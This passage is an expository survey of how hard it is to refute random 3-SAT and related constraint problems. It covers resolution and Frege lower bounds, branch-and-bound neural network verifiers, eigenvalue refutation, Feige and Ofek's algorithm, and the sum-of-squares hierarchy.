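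For the lower bound, the expansion argument works up to $s_0 \approx n/\Delta^{2+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed ε > 0, if we replace 1.6 with a number close enough to 1.5. The required width is of the same order, and the width–size relation converts it into the proof lengths below. Beame and colleagues had proved the bound for general resolution with a more complicated argument, and learned of Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's method as their paper went to press.

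| Type of proof | Length for random 3-SAT | Range in which this exceeds every polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking in a fixed order | $2^{\Theta(n/\Delta)}$ | up to about $n^2/\log n$ clauses |
| Any backtracking | at least $2^{\Omega(n/\Delta^{2+\varepsilon})}$ | up to about $n^{1.5}$ clauses |
| Any resolution proof | at least $2^{\Omega(n/\Delta^{4+\varepsilon})}$ | up to about $n^{1.25}$ clauses |

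A better range is known than the one in the last row. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) credits Ben-Sasson and Wigderson with showing that random 3-SAT formulas with $n^{1.5-\varepsilon}$ clauses have no resolution refutations of subexponential length. In *How Random CSPs Fool Hierarchies*, Chan, Ng and Peng prove a slightly sharper width bound, of order $n/(\Delta^2 \log \Delta)$, by a method that also yields bounds for the sum-of-squares hierarchy.

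These bounds don't settle whether resolution has polynomial-length proofs when a formula has between $n^{1.5}$ and $n^2/\log n$ clauses. Eigenvalue methods can refute formulas in polynomial time from about $n^{1.5}$ clauses. With that many clauses, the procedure of Beame and colleagues tries $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ cases, so this kind of case analysis is a poor way to refute even formulas that other methods refute efficiently.

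### Stronger proof systems

A formula may need a long resolution proof only because resolution is weak, even if other methods refute it easily. For example, resolution needs exponential length to refute certain systems of parity equations, called Tseitin formulas, that Gaussian elimination refutes easily. The subexponential k-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is also faster than resolution for large enough $n$. Dias and Lima give its running time at constant density as $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which eventually drops below $2^{\kappa n}$. Researchers in proof complexity, the study of proof length, therefore try to extend the lower bounds to proof systems whose lines can express more than a clause.

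The lines of a polynomial calculus proof are polynomials, and their degree is the analogue of width in resolution. Exponential lower bounds for random 3-SAT in this system have been known for more than twenty years. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, determines the degree almost exactly for longer clauses, with proofs that came mainly from two OpenAI models. If the clause length k grows with n, but no faster than log n, refuting a random formula with $n2^k$ clauses requires a degree above $n/2 - 4n/\sqrt{k}$, and a degree of about $n/2 - n \ln k/2k$ is enough.

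Lower bounds have been harder to prove for cutting planes, a system that reasons with linear inequalities over the integers. *Random CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes* (2017) gives a lower bound for random formulas, but only for clauses whose length grows like log n. In 2024, Gryaznov and Talebanfard called reducing this length an intriguing open problem. A related result, *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs is Hard* (2025), still concerns clauses of length log n.

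Much less is known about Frege systems, in which each line can be any Boolean formula. Even when the lines have bounded depth (a fixed number of alternations between connectives), the best known lower bound for random 3-SAT with a linear number of clauses is barely more than linear. Gryaznov and Talebanfard proved that a depth-d refutation needs on the order of $n^{1+\varepsilon_d}$ steps, where $\varepsilon_d$ shrinks exponentially as d grows. Theorists expect the shortest refutations to be far longer, but nothing proved so far rules out a polynomial-length refutation at some fixed depth.

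If the lines may also count modulo a prime, superpolynomial lower bounds are known only at depth 2. Conneryd obtains one for random formulas with clauses of growing length by combining the degree bound with a 2026 theorem of Pang. The same method can't reach depth 3, because the degree these formulas require isn't quite high enough. In September 2026, *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, by Braun, gave the first exponential lower bound for resolution over parities, which replaces the literals in a clause with linear equations modulo 2. The bound applies to formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing, not to random formulas.

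### Verifiers that split on ReLU units

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how a verifier splits a claim into cases when it can't settle the claim directly. The verifier picks a ReLU unit and treats its two phases, active and inactive, as separate cases. The sign of the unit's weighted sum z determines its phase. The verifier then repeats this within each case, forming a tree. At each node, it bounds the values the other units can take and closes the node if those bounds rule out a bad output. In a toy network from *Learning to Split* (2025), making one unit inactive immediately contradicts the bad output, so a single split eliminates half of the tree.

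A tree proves the claim if every branch is closed. Each closed branch has a short justification, typically a combination of linear inequalities that adds up to a contradiction, so the certificate's size depends mainly on the number of branches. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits could be exponential in the number of neurons.

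The resolution bounds show that this does happen for networks that encode random formulas with one unit per clause. The bad output is again 0, meaning no clauses are violated, and Sälzer and Lange's two-unit check keeps each input x at 0 or 1. The verifier considered here uses the standard linear relaxation, which lets the output of an undecided unit lie anywhere in the triangle spanned by its two phases.

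When this verifier splits on a unit of the check, it forces x to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, just as a backtracking solver does. Splitting on a clause's unit gains nothing, because an output of 0 already requires every clause's unit to output 0, so the "inactive" case is the same problem as before the split.

The verifier also can't close branches any earlier than a solver could. The relaxation allows every undecided input to be 1/2, so two undecided literals can add up to one true literal. As long as each clause has a true literal or at least two undecided ones, the relaxation contains a point with output 0 and the verifier must keep splitting. If a clause has one undecided literal and no true one, the relaxation forces that literal to be true, as an ordinary solver would.

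The verifier's tree is therefore a backtracking tree, apart from polynomial factors. For almost all random 3-SAT formulas at a constant density above the threshold, it has $2^{\Omega(n)}$ nodes. Verifiers such as *PICID* (2025) learn clauses from conflicts, but on these networks they are subject to the bound for general resolution, which is also exponential. Unlike the conclusion that rests on Feige's hypothesis, this one needs no conjecture, but it covers only verifiers that reason in this way. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024) adds linear inequalities to tighten the relaxation, so a resolution bound doesn't automatically apply to it.

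The bound does not transfer to networks in general. In the encoded formulas, a useful split fixes one variable, but in an ordinary network z depends on many inputs, so a split divides the input space along a slanted plane. The closest proof system is from *Stabbing Planes* (2017). It branches on linear inequalities with integer coefficients and ends each branch when no point is left. It has short proofs for the Tseitin formulas that are exponentially hard for resolution. It can also simulate cutting planes efficiently, so a superpolynomial bound for it on random 3-SAT would settle the open problem for cutting planes as well. A verifier is more restricted because it can split only along the planes that the network's units define, which may or may not be useful.

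There seems to be no theorem on how large these trees must be for trained networks. Experience with SAT solvers is a reason not to guess the size from random formulas. Buss and Nordström report that solvers routinely handle practical formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, but that no solver can handle some formulas with a few hundred. The same resolution bounds apply to both kinds of formula, and theorists still lack a good explanation of why the large practical ones have short proofs that solvers can find.

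## Refutation by eigenvalues and the number of clauses it needs

A solver that works by case analysis rules out assignments in groups, and on random formulas it must go through very many of them. Eigenvalue (spectral) methods rule out all assignments at once with an inequality from linear algebra. They are simplest for k-XOR with even k, and the refutation of 3-SAT builds on that case.

### From constraints to a matrix

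Write true as −1 and false as +1 again, so that a 2-XOR constraint is an equation $x_i x_j = b$, where b is 1 or −1. Take three variables and the constraints $x_1x_2 = -1$, $x_1x_3 = -1$ and $x_2x_3 = -1$. They require all three variables to differ from one another, which is impossible with only two values. To prove this with an eigenvalue, put b/2 in the cells (i, j) and (j, i) of a matrix for each constraint:

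$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For any assignment x, $x^T M x$ is the sum of $b\,x_i x_j$ over the constraints, to which each satisfied constraint contributes 1 and each violated one contributes −1. Because M is symmetric, $v^T M v \le \lambda \|v\|^2$ for every vector v, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M and $\|v\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of v. Here λ = 1/2, and $\|x\|^2 = 3$ for every assignment, so the satisfied constraints outnumber the violated ones by at most 1.5. Satisfying all three constraints would make this difference 3, so no assignment satisfies all three.

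In 4-XOR each constraint is an equation $x_i x_j x_k x_l = b$. The advantage of an assignment over a coin flip is the fraction of constraints it satisfies minus the fraction it violates:

$$\Psi(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum b\, x_i x_j x_k x_l.$$

An assignment with advantage Ψ satisfies a fraction (1 + Ψ)/2 of the constraints. Following Kothari and Tudose, we split the four variables of each constraint into two pairs and use a matrix M whose rows and columns stand for pairs of variables. It has n² rows. For each constraint, b/2 goes into the cell in row (i, j) and column (k, l), and into its mirror image. Let y be the vector with n² entries $y_{(i,j)} = x_i x_j$. All its entries are 1 or −1, so $\|y\|^2 = n^2$, and

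$$\Psi(x) = \frac{y^T M y}{m} \le \frac{n^2 \lambda}{m}.$$

The size of λ depends on how well the signs in M cancel. If every b is 1, they don't cancel at all, and λ is at least m/n², which gives the useless bound Ψ ≤ 1. If the signs are independent coin flips, a standard result called the matrix Khintchine inequality says that λ is almost surely at most a constant times $\sqrt{d \log n}$, where d is the number of nonzero entries in the fullest row. An average row has 2m/n² of them. With at least n² log n constraints, the fullest row almost surely has no more than a constant multiple of this, so for some constant C

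$$\Psi(x) \le \frac{n^2}{m} \cdot C\sqrt{\frac{m \log n}{n^2}} = C\sqrt{\frac{n^2 \log n}{m}}.$$

This is small once m is well above n² log n. For example, with 1,000 variables and 200 million constraints, each row of the matrix has about 400 nonzero entries. By the usual estimate for such random matrices, λ is near 20, so the method certifies that no assignment satisfies more than about 55% of the constraints.

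The true maximum in this example is almost surely below 50.2%. In general, the largest advantage of any assignment is at most about $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is small when m is a large multiple of n. The eigenvalue bound is weaker because λ covers every vector with n² entries, and only a tiny minority of them come from assignments. But λ can be computed in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to maximize over the assignments alone that quickly.

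The factor log n comes partly from uneven rows. When m is close to n², some rows have far more entries than average. Schmidhuber and Hastings (2026), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR*, point out that if a row has q entries of size 1 and the rows it connects to are otherwise nearly empty, that part of the matrix alone has an eigenvalue of about √q. Dividing each entry by a factor that grows with the number of entries in its row and column corrects for this. This weakens the bound only slightly, because the weighted length of y is the same for every assignment. Kothari and Tudose use this weighting, and Schmidhuber and Hastings combine it with a more exact estimate of the eigenvalue to remove the logarithm entirely. Their result also covers larger matrices, which need fewer constraints but more time.

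### Why the eigenvalue is a certificate

The inequality $y^T M y \le \lambda \|y\|^2$ holds for every symmetric matrix, including one an adversary has altered. The argument uses randomness only to show that λ will usually be small. If an adversary hides an assignment that satisfies every constraint, that assignment has Ψ = 1, so λ is at least m/n². The algorithm then outputs "don't know", as the rule against errors requires.

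A person who doubts the computed eigenvalue can ask for further evidence. If λ is at most t, then the matrix $tI - M$, where I is the identity matrix, can be written as $B^T B$ for some matrix B. It follows that

$$t\|y\|^2 - y^T M y = \|By\|^2 \ge 0,$$

and checking this only takes a matrix multiplication. Computers find eigenvalues and factors only approximately, so a careful certificate also allows for a small rounding error. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, and Allen and colleagues use this to show that all their eigenvalue refutations are also low-degree proofs in the sum-of-squares system.

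For even k, Kothari and Tudose let an adversary choose which variables appear in each constraint and require only that the right-hand sides b be independent coin flips. The weighted matrix still gives a refutation from about $n^{k/2} \log n$ constraints.

### Constraints with an odd number of variables

We can't split the three variables in a 3-XOR constraint into two equal groups. Indexing the rows by one variable and the columns by the other two gives an $n \times n^2$ matrix. The same kind of calculation gives a bound of about $\sqrt{n^2/m}$, so this direct approach needs about $n^2$ constraints.

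A better method pairs up constraints that share a variable. Write $W_i(x)$ for the sum of $b\,x_j x_k$ over the constraints whose first variable is $x_i$. Then $m\Psi(x)$ is the sum of $x_i W_i(x)$ over all i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(m\Psi(x))^2 \le n \sum_i W_i(x)^2.$$

Expanding the squares produces one 4-XOR term, $b b'\, x_j x_k x_{j'} x_{k'}$, for each pair of constraints with the same first variable. About $m/n$ constraints start with any given variable, so there are about $n(m/n)^2 = m^2/n$ terms. The eigenvalue method needs about $n^2$ terms to refute 4-XOR, so $m^2/n$ must be at least about $n^2$, and $m$ must be at least about $n^{3/2}$.

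Each b appears in many products, so the signs bb' are no longer independent and the matrix Khintchine inequality doesn't apply directly. Allen and colleagues index the rows by (j, j') and the columns by (k, k'), so that every row and column takes one variable from each of the two constraints. This makes the matrix behave more like one with independent entries. They then bound its norm by counting the closed walks through its cells that use every sign b an even number of times, since all other walks contribute zero on average.

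These two methods, one for even k and one for odd k, strongly refute k-XOR from about $n^{k/2}$ constraints, the spectral threshold. When k is odd, the version by Allen and colleagues needs more constraints by a factor of a power of log n. Schmidhuber and Hastings credit d'Orsi and Trevisan with removing this factor.

### From XOR to 3-SAT

Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be the values of a clause's three literals, with +1 for false. The following expression is 1 if the clause is violated and 0 otherwise:

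$$\frac{(1+z_1)(1+z_2)(1+z_3)}{8} = \frac{1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3}{8}.$$

Averaging this over all the clauses gives the fraction that the assignment violates. A random formula negates each variable in a clause with probability 1/2, so each of the seven terms after the 1 averages to the advantage in a random XOR instance with one, two or three variables per constraint. Counting how often each variable appears plain and negated bounds the averages of the terms with one literal. Bounding the terms with two literals takes about n clauses, up to a logarithm, and bounding the term with all three takes about $n^{3/2}$. If the algorithm certifies that all seven averages lie between −ε and ε for every assignment, it has strongly refuted the formula, because every assignment must then violate at least a fraction (1 − 7ε)/8 of the clauses.

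When a network encodes a formula with one ReLU unit per clause, its output is the number of violated clauses. With well over $n^{3/2}$ units, the eigenvalue method therefore certifies that the minimum output over all 0/1 inputs is high, without splitting on any unit. The method would still be sound if the network's signs followed some pattern, but the eigenvalues might then be too large to prove anything.

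### Feige and Ofek's algorithm

The case analysis of Beame and colleagues needs about $n^2/\log n$ clauses to run in polynomial time. In 2001, Goerdt and Krivelevich introduced eigenvalue methods and refuted random 4-SAT formulas with $n^2$ clauses, up to a power of $\log n$. In the same year, Friedman and Goerdt reached $n^{3/2+\varepsilon}$ clauses for 3-SAT.

Feige and Ofek (2007), in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas*, lowered this to a constant times $n^{3/2}$ with an algorithm simple enough to run. It looks for pairs of clauses that share two literals, such as "x or w or u" and "y or w or u", so its matrices have about $n$ rows rather than $n^2$. A random formula with $cn^{3/2}$ clauses contains about $c^2n/8$ pairs that agree in their second and third literals. The algorithm ignores the other clauses and refutes the formula made up of these pairs.

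It first certifies that any satisfying assignment would make an odd number of literals true in nearly every selected clause. This takes two checks:

- Counting plain and negated occurrences shows that no assignment makes much more than 3/2 literals per clause true on average.
- An eigenvalue bound shows that no assignment makes much more than three quarters of the clauses mixed, with at least one true and one false literal.

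A satisfying assignment leaves no clause with three false literals, so at least about a quarter of the clauses would have three true ones. These clauses contribute at least about 3/4 to the average of 3/2 true literals per clause. The remaining clauses, about three quarters of the total, each need at least one true literal, which accounts for the other 3/4, so nearly all of them must have exactly one.

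An odd number of true literals means $z_1z_2z_3 = -1$. For the pair above, this gives xwu = −1 and ywu = −1. Multiplying the two equations gives xy = 1, so x = y. An assignment that satisfies the formula would have to satisfy nearly all of these two-variable equations. But in a random formula the equations are essentially random, and a further eigenvalue bound certifies that no assignment satisfies much more than half of them. This contradiction refutes the formula. The refutation is weak because the selected clauses are only a small part of the original formula.

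Feige and Ofek tested the algorithm on random formulas with 50,000 variables and 27,335,932 clauses, or about $2.4n^{3/2}$. For these tests they also matched clauses that share two variables in other positions or with different negations, and let one clause belong to several pairs. In the run they describe in detail, the algorithm found 2,689,832 pairs. The proof works only if the combined error from the counts and the eigenvalues is below 0.5, and in this run it was 0.497. Computing the eigenvalues took 63 minutes on a 1.7 GHz processor with 2 gigabytes of memory. The algorithm refuted every formula they generated at this density, but failed at significantly lower densities.

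These formulas have about 547 clauses per variable, 128 times the satisfiability threshold. Case analysis would still be impractical. Each case needs more than 50,000 two-literal clauses for a contradiction, and to leave that many, the analysis would have to fix about 61 variables, which makes $2 \times 10^{18}$ cases. Feige and Ofek did not seriously test how other refutation programs handle formulas of this size.

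### Which constraints are easier

The exponent 3/2 applies to only some types of constraint on three variables. Allen and colleagues found a property that determines how many constraints their method needs. A probability distribution on k true/false values is t-wise uniform if any t of the values, taken on their own, behave like t independent fair coin flips. A type of constraint on k literals supports such a distribution if some t-wise uniform distribution uses only settings of the literals that satisfy the constraint. Allen and colleagues proved that if a type of constraint supports no t-wise uniform distribution for some t ≥ 2, a polynomial-time algorithm can refute random instances with $n^{t/2}$ constraints, up to a power of log n.

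For a 3-XOR constraint that requires an odd number of true literals, the satisfying settings are:

| First literal | Second literal | Third literal |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | true |
| true | true | true |

Any two columns of these four rows contain each of the four combinations of true and false exactly once, so picking a row at random gives a 2-wise uniform distribution. No distribution over these rows can be 3-wise uniform, because that would require all eight settings to be equally likely, including the four that violate the constraint. So the smallest t that 3-XOR doesn't support is 3, which gives $n^{3/2}$. More generally, *Extended Formulation Lower Bounds for Refuting Random CSPs* (2019) notes that picking a satisfying setting of k-XOR at random gives a (k − 1)-wise uniform distribution.

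The four rows in the table also satisfy a 3-SAT clause, so 3-SAT supports a 2-wise uniform distribution too. Picking at random from all seven satisfying settings would not give one, since each literal would be true with probability 4/7. A 3-wise uniform distribution would again have to include the setting with three false literals, which doesn't satisfy the clause. 3-SAT therefore has the same exponent as 3-XOR.

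A constraint that requires its three literals not to be all equal is satisfied only when two agree and the third differs, so the sum $z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3$ is then always −1. A 2-wise uniform distribution would make this sum average to 0, so the constraint doesn't support one, and about n constraints are enough for refutation. This is why Feige and Ofek can certify the limit on mixed clauses while keeping only a number of clauses proportional to n. Constraints on many variables can also be comparatively easy to refute. For an odd k of at least 25, the constraint that most of k literals be true supports no 4-wise uniform distribution, so about n² constraints are enough however large k is.

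An assignment produces a pattern of true and false literals in each constraint. With about $n^{t/2}$ constraints, the XOR bounds certify that, for every assignment, the distribution of these patterns is close to t-wise uniform. If no t-wise uniform distribution consists only of satisfying patterns, every assignment must violate a fixed fraction of the constraints. For 3-SAT with t = 3, all eight patterns are about equally common, so every assignment violates about an eighth of the clauses.

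This argument relies on random negations, which keep an assignment from benefiting from making most variables true. Many problems have no negations. In graph coloring, a constraint requires two neighboring points to have different colors. Chan, d'Orsi and Xu (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals*, replace uniformity with what they call t-wise independence, where any t values behave like independent draws from one common distribution, which may favor some values over others. Two independent draws from the same finite set of colors sometimes coincide, so no 2-wise independent distribution always satisfies a coloring constraint. A number of edges proportional to n is therefore enough to refute the claim that a random graph can be colored with a fixed number of colors.

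### The hard region for 3-SAT

Almost every random 3-SAT formula is already unsatisfiable, and so can be refuted, with far fewer than $n^{3/2}$ clauses. In October 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* proved this for 4.268 clauses per variable. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, lowered the bound to 4.26678429403, the value physicists had predicted for the threshold.

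| Variables (n) | Clauses at the satisfiability threshold (about 4.267n) | $n^{3/2}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,267 | 31,623 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,267,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 234 |

The column for $n^{3/2}$ leaves out the constant factor, so it doesn't show exactly when an algorithm starts to work. If the factor of 2.4 from Feige and Ofek's experiments also held at these sizes, the numbers would be about 77,000 and 2.4 billion. The ratio grows like √n whatever the constant is.

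The hard region lies between the two columns, where formulas almost surely have no solution but no known polynomial-time algorithm refutes most of them. The exponent has not improved since 2001. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, confirm that polynomial-time strong refutation of ordinary random 3-SAT still needs about √n clauses per variable. But for the quantum version, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that works at a large constant density. It exploits the noncommutativity of quantum constraints, which has no counterpart in ordinary 3-SAT.

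At least one natural alternative to these eigenvalue methods also fails in the hard region. It turns the formula into a graph with seven points per clause, one for each way to satisfy the clause, and connects two points if they give the same variable different values. The size of the largest set of unconnected points then equals the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. The Lovász theta function gives an upper limit on this size and takes polynomial time to compute. In *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovász theta function* (2006), Feige and Ofek proved that for random formulas with slightly fewer than $n^{3/2}$ clauses, this limit almost surely equals the total number of clauses, so it can't rule out that the formula is satisfiable.

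The subexponential algorithms of October 2026 reach most of the hard region only indirectly, by ignoring some of the clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that the running-time bound $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ is below $2^n$ only if m grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$, and most of the hard region is denser than that. But a refutation algorithm can keep only the first 5n clauses, which almost surely have no solution by themselves, and run the subexponential algorithm on those. Larger versions of the matrix M also refute formulas with fewer than $n^{3/2}$ clauses, but they take more than polynomial time. Short certificates exist in part of the hard region, from about $n^{1.4}$ clauses, although nobody knows how to find them in polynomial time.

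## Trading time for clauses: the sum-of-squares hierarchy

The eigenvalue method needs about $n^{3/2}$ clauses to refute random 3-SAT in polynomial time. With larger matrices, it needs fewer clauses but more time. The sum-of-squares (SoS) hierarchy is a series of proof systems, ordered by degree, that includes all of these eigenvalue refutations. Theorists have proved that SoS can't achieve a much better tradeoff between clauses and time.

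### Proofs that add up squares

With true as −1 and false as +1, every variable satisfies $x_i^2 = 1$, and the fraction of constraints that an assignment x satisfies is a polynomial P(x). Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, define a degree-d SoS proof that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction c as an identity

$$c - P(x) = \sum_i q_i(x)^2.$$

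Each square may have degree at most d, and one may replace any $x_j^2$ by 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so P(x) never exceeds c. Anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the squares. The proof has size at most $n^{O(d)}$. Semidefinite programming (optimization over matrices with no negative eigenvalues) finds such a proof in time $n^{O(d)}$ if one exists whose coefficients don't need too many digits.

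The constraints $x_1x_2 = -1$, $x_1x_3 = -1$ and $x_2x_3 = -1$ can't all hold. Let $s = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, so that the number of satisfied constraints minus the number of violated ones is −s. Two identities limit −s:

$$\tfrac32 + s = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2, \qquad 1 + s = \tfrac14 (1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)^2.$$

The first has degree 2 and shows that −s is at most 1.5, the same bound the eigenvalue gave. The second has degree 4 and shows that −s is at most 1, which is the true maximum because making one variable differ from the other two satisfies two constraints and violates one.

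### Fake averages

We can use a pseudo-expectation to show that no degree-2 proof gives a better bound than 1.5. A pseudo-expectation is a rule Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most d, as if that number were the polynomial's average over some distribution of solutions. It must be linear, give 1 for the constant 1, treat $x_j^2$ as 1, and never give a negative number for the square of a polynomial of degree at most d/2. True averages meet all these conditions, but so do some rules that are not averages over any distribution of solutions.

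In the example, let Ẽ give 0 for each variable and −1/2 for each product of two different variables. For a polynomial $q = a_0 + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + a_3x_3$,

$$\tilde{E}[q^2] = a_0^2 + \tfrac12\left[(a_1-a_2)^2 + (a_1-a_3)^2 + (a_2-a_3)^2\right] \ge 0,$$

so Ẽ is a valid pseudo-expectation of degree 2. It gives −s an average of 1.5. No real distribution can do this, since two of the three variables always agree and −s is therefore at most 1 for every assignment. A degree-4 test exposes the fake: the square of $1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ gets an average of −2.

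In general, if a degree-d pseudo-expectation Ẽ gives P an average of v, no degree-d proof can establish a bound c below v. Applying Ẽ to both sides of the identity would make the left side negative and the right side nonnegative. Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017), in *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*, note that at degree 2n every pseudo-expectation is a true average. Verifiers that use linear relaxations get stuck at the point where every input of a network equals 1/2. That point is a cruder fake that only has to pass linear tests.

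### What linear programs can refute

The Sherali–Adams hierarchy uses linear instead of semidefinite programming. It requires only that any R variables look as if they came from a real distribution. Suppose that, of three variables, any two are both +1 with probability 1/4 and differ with probability 3/4, with either one equally likely to be the +1. Each variable then averages 1/4, and each product of two averages −1/2. The sum of the three variables averages 3/4, but its square averages zero, which is impossible for a real quantity with a nonzero average. Sherali–Adams with R = 2 accepts these pairwise distributions. SoS rejects them already at degree 2, because the square of $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 3/4$ would average −9/16.

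This weakness matters for 3-XOR because the usual refutation uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to pair constraints that share a variable, and Sherali–Adams fakes can violate that inequality. O'Donnell and Schramm showed that linear programs with constant R refute random k-XOR from about $n^{k/2+\varepsilon}$ constraints when k is even. For odd k, their proof needed about √n times as many. Kothari and Lin (2026), in *An Approximate Cauchy-Schwarz Inequality and Improved Bounds for Sherali-Adams Refutation*, proved that the inequality still holds up to an added error that shrinks as R grows. Their result reduces the number of constraints that linear programs need to refute 3-XOR from about $n^2$ to $n^{3/2+\delta}$, close to the spectral threshold, for any fixed δ > 0, with R depending on δ.

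### Matrices indexed by sets of variables

Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm found that the number of constraints can fall smoothly as the running time rises. For any ℓ from a constant up to nearly n, SoS of degree about ℓ almost surely certifies that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of a random k-XOR instance, once

$$m \ge n\left(\frac{n}{\ell}\right)^{k/2-1}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on ε and k. The time is about $n^{O(\ell)}$. Through the translation from SAT to XOR, the same exchange holds for strong refutation of random k-SAT.

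Their proof relies on long calculations. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, 2019) gives a much shorter proof for even k. It uses what later papers call Kikuchi matrices, after an approximation from statistical physics. For 4-XOR, each row and column stands for a set of ℓ variables. A constraint on four variables puts its right-hand side b into the cell (S, T) if S and T differ in exactly those four variables, two of them in S and two in T. In an example from *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices* (Kothari and Xu, 2025), ℓ is 6, S contains variables 1 to 6, and T contains variables 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, so the cell belongs to the constraint on variables 5, 6, 7 and 8.

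Given an assignment x, let $y_S$ be the product of the variables in S. In $y_S y_T$ the shared variables appear squared and drop out, which leaves the product of the four variables in the constraint. If the matrix M has N rows with an average of D nonzero entries each, then the advantage of x over a coin flip is

$$\Psi(x) = \frac{y^T M y}{N D} \le \frac{\lambda}{D},$$

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. For random right-hand sides, λ is at most about $\sqrt{D \log N}$, up to a constant factor, provided D is large enough that no row is much fuller than the average. Since log N is at most ℓ log n,

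$$\Psi(x) \le C\sqrt{\frac{\ell \log n}{D}}.$$

A constraint has an entry in row S if S contains exactly two of its four variables, which happens for a fraction of about $6(\ell/n)^2$ of the rows. So D is about $6m\ell^2/n^2$. The number of entries per row grows like ℓ², while the penalty for having more rows grows only like ℓ. The bound therefore becomes small once m is well above $(n^2/\ell)\log n$, which is the trade-off for k = 4. For 2-XOR both grow like ℓ, so larger matrices don't help.

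Wein and colleagues give explicit constants. With 1,000 variables, their theorem guarantees a certificate that no assignment satisfies more than 55% of the constraints in a random 4-XOR instance if the instance has about 3.2 billion constraints at ℓ = 2, or about 300 million at ℓ = 10. Far fewer constraints probably suffice at ℓ = 2 than the theorem requires. Raising ℓ from 2 to 10 increases the matrix from 499,500 rows to about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$, so even a tenfold reduction in constraints is out of practical reach.

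Odd k was harder to handle. Wein and colleagues suggested a natural version of the matrix, but Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar (2021), in *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation*, proved that its largest eigenvalue is too big even for random instances. They repaired the method by deleting the overfull rows and bounding those rows' contribution separately. Their analysis needed about $(\log n)^{4k+1}$ times as many constraints as the formula. Hsieh, Kothari and Mohanty (2022), in *A simple and sharper proof of the hypergraph Moore bound*, reduced this factor to a single logarithm, and Schmidhuber and Hastings removed it for random k-XOR when ℓ is somewhat below n.

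Logarithmic factors matter here because they end up in the exponent of the running time. At density Δ, the trade-off requires ℓ to be about $n/\Delta^{2/(k-2)}$, which is $n/\Delta^2$ for 3-XOR. If an analysis requires log n times more constraints than necessary, ℓ therefore grows by a factor of $(\log n)^2$. With a million variables and natural logarithms, the exponent becomes about 190 times larger.

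### The trade-off for 3-XOR

For k = 3, the required number of constraints is $n\sqrt{n/\ell}$, which equals $n^{5/4}$ at ℓ = √n. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| ℓ | Constraints | Running time | Constraints for a million variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | $n^{3/2}$ | polynomial | 1 billion |
| √n | $n^{5/4}$ | $2^{O(\sqrt n \log n)}$ | 32 million |
| proportional to n | proportional to n | exponential | a few million |

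In the middle row, ℓ is 1,000 for a million variables, and a matrix indexed by sets of 1,000 variables has more than $10^{3400}$ rows. That is far fewer than the roughly $10^{301{,}030}$ assignments, but still too many for anyone ever to carry out the computation. In the last row, SoS is no longer clearly better than trying every assignment.

On random 3-SAT, the case analysis of Beame and colleagues takes time $2^{O(n/\Delta)}$, while SoS takes $2^{O((n/\Delta^2)\log n)}$. SoS is therefore faster once Δ is well above log n.

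### Matching lower bounds

In 2001, Grigoriev proved that SoS needs degree proportional to n to refute XOR systems whose constraints spread out well over the variables. Schoenebeck rediscovered the argument in 2008 and applied it to random k-XOR and k-SAT at higher densities. Kothari and colleagues extended the bound to every type of constraint. Let t ≥ 3 be the smallest number such that the constraint doesn't support a t-wise uniform distribution. At density Δ, SoS then almost surely fails to refute a random instance unless its degree is at least about

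$$\frac{n}{\Delta^{2/(t-2)} \log \Delta}.$$

For 3-SAT and 3-XOR, t is 3, so the bound is $n/(\Delta^2 \log \Delta)$. This is proportional to n at constant density and is √n up to a logarithmic factor at $\Delta = n^{1/4}$. The bound no longer rules out constant degree once Δ is within a logarithmic factor of √n. These are the three points in the table. Chan, Ng and Peng's lower bound on the width of resolution proofs has the same form.

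The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it applies only to SoS, and other algorithms beat SoS on some problems. Kothari and colleagues use a theorem of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer to extend it to all semidefinite programs of polynomial size, showing that none can refute these instances with noticeably fewer than $n^{t/2}$ constraints.

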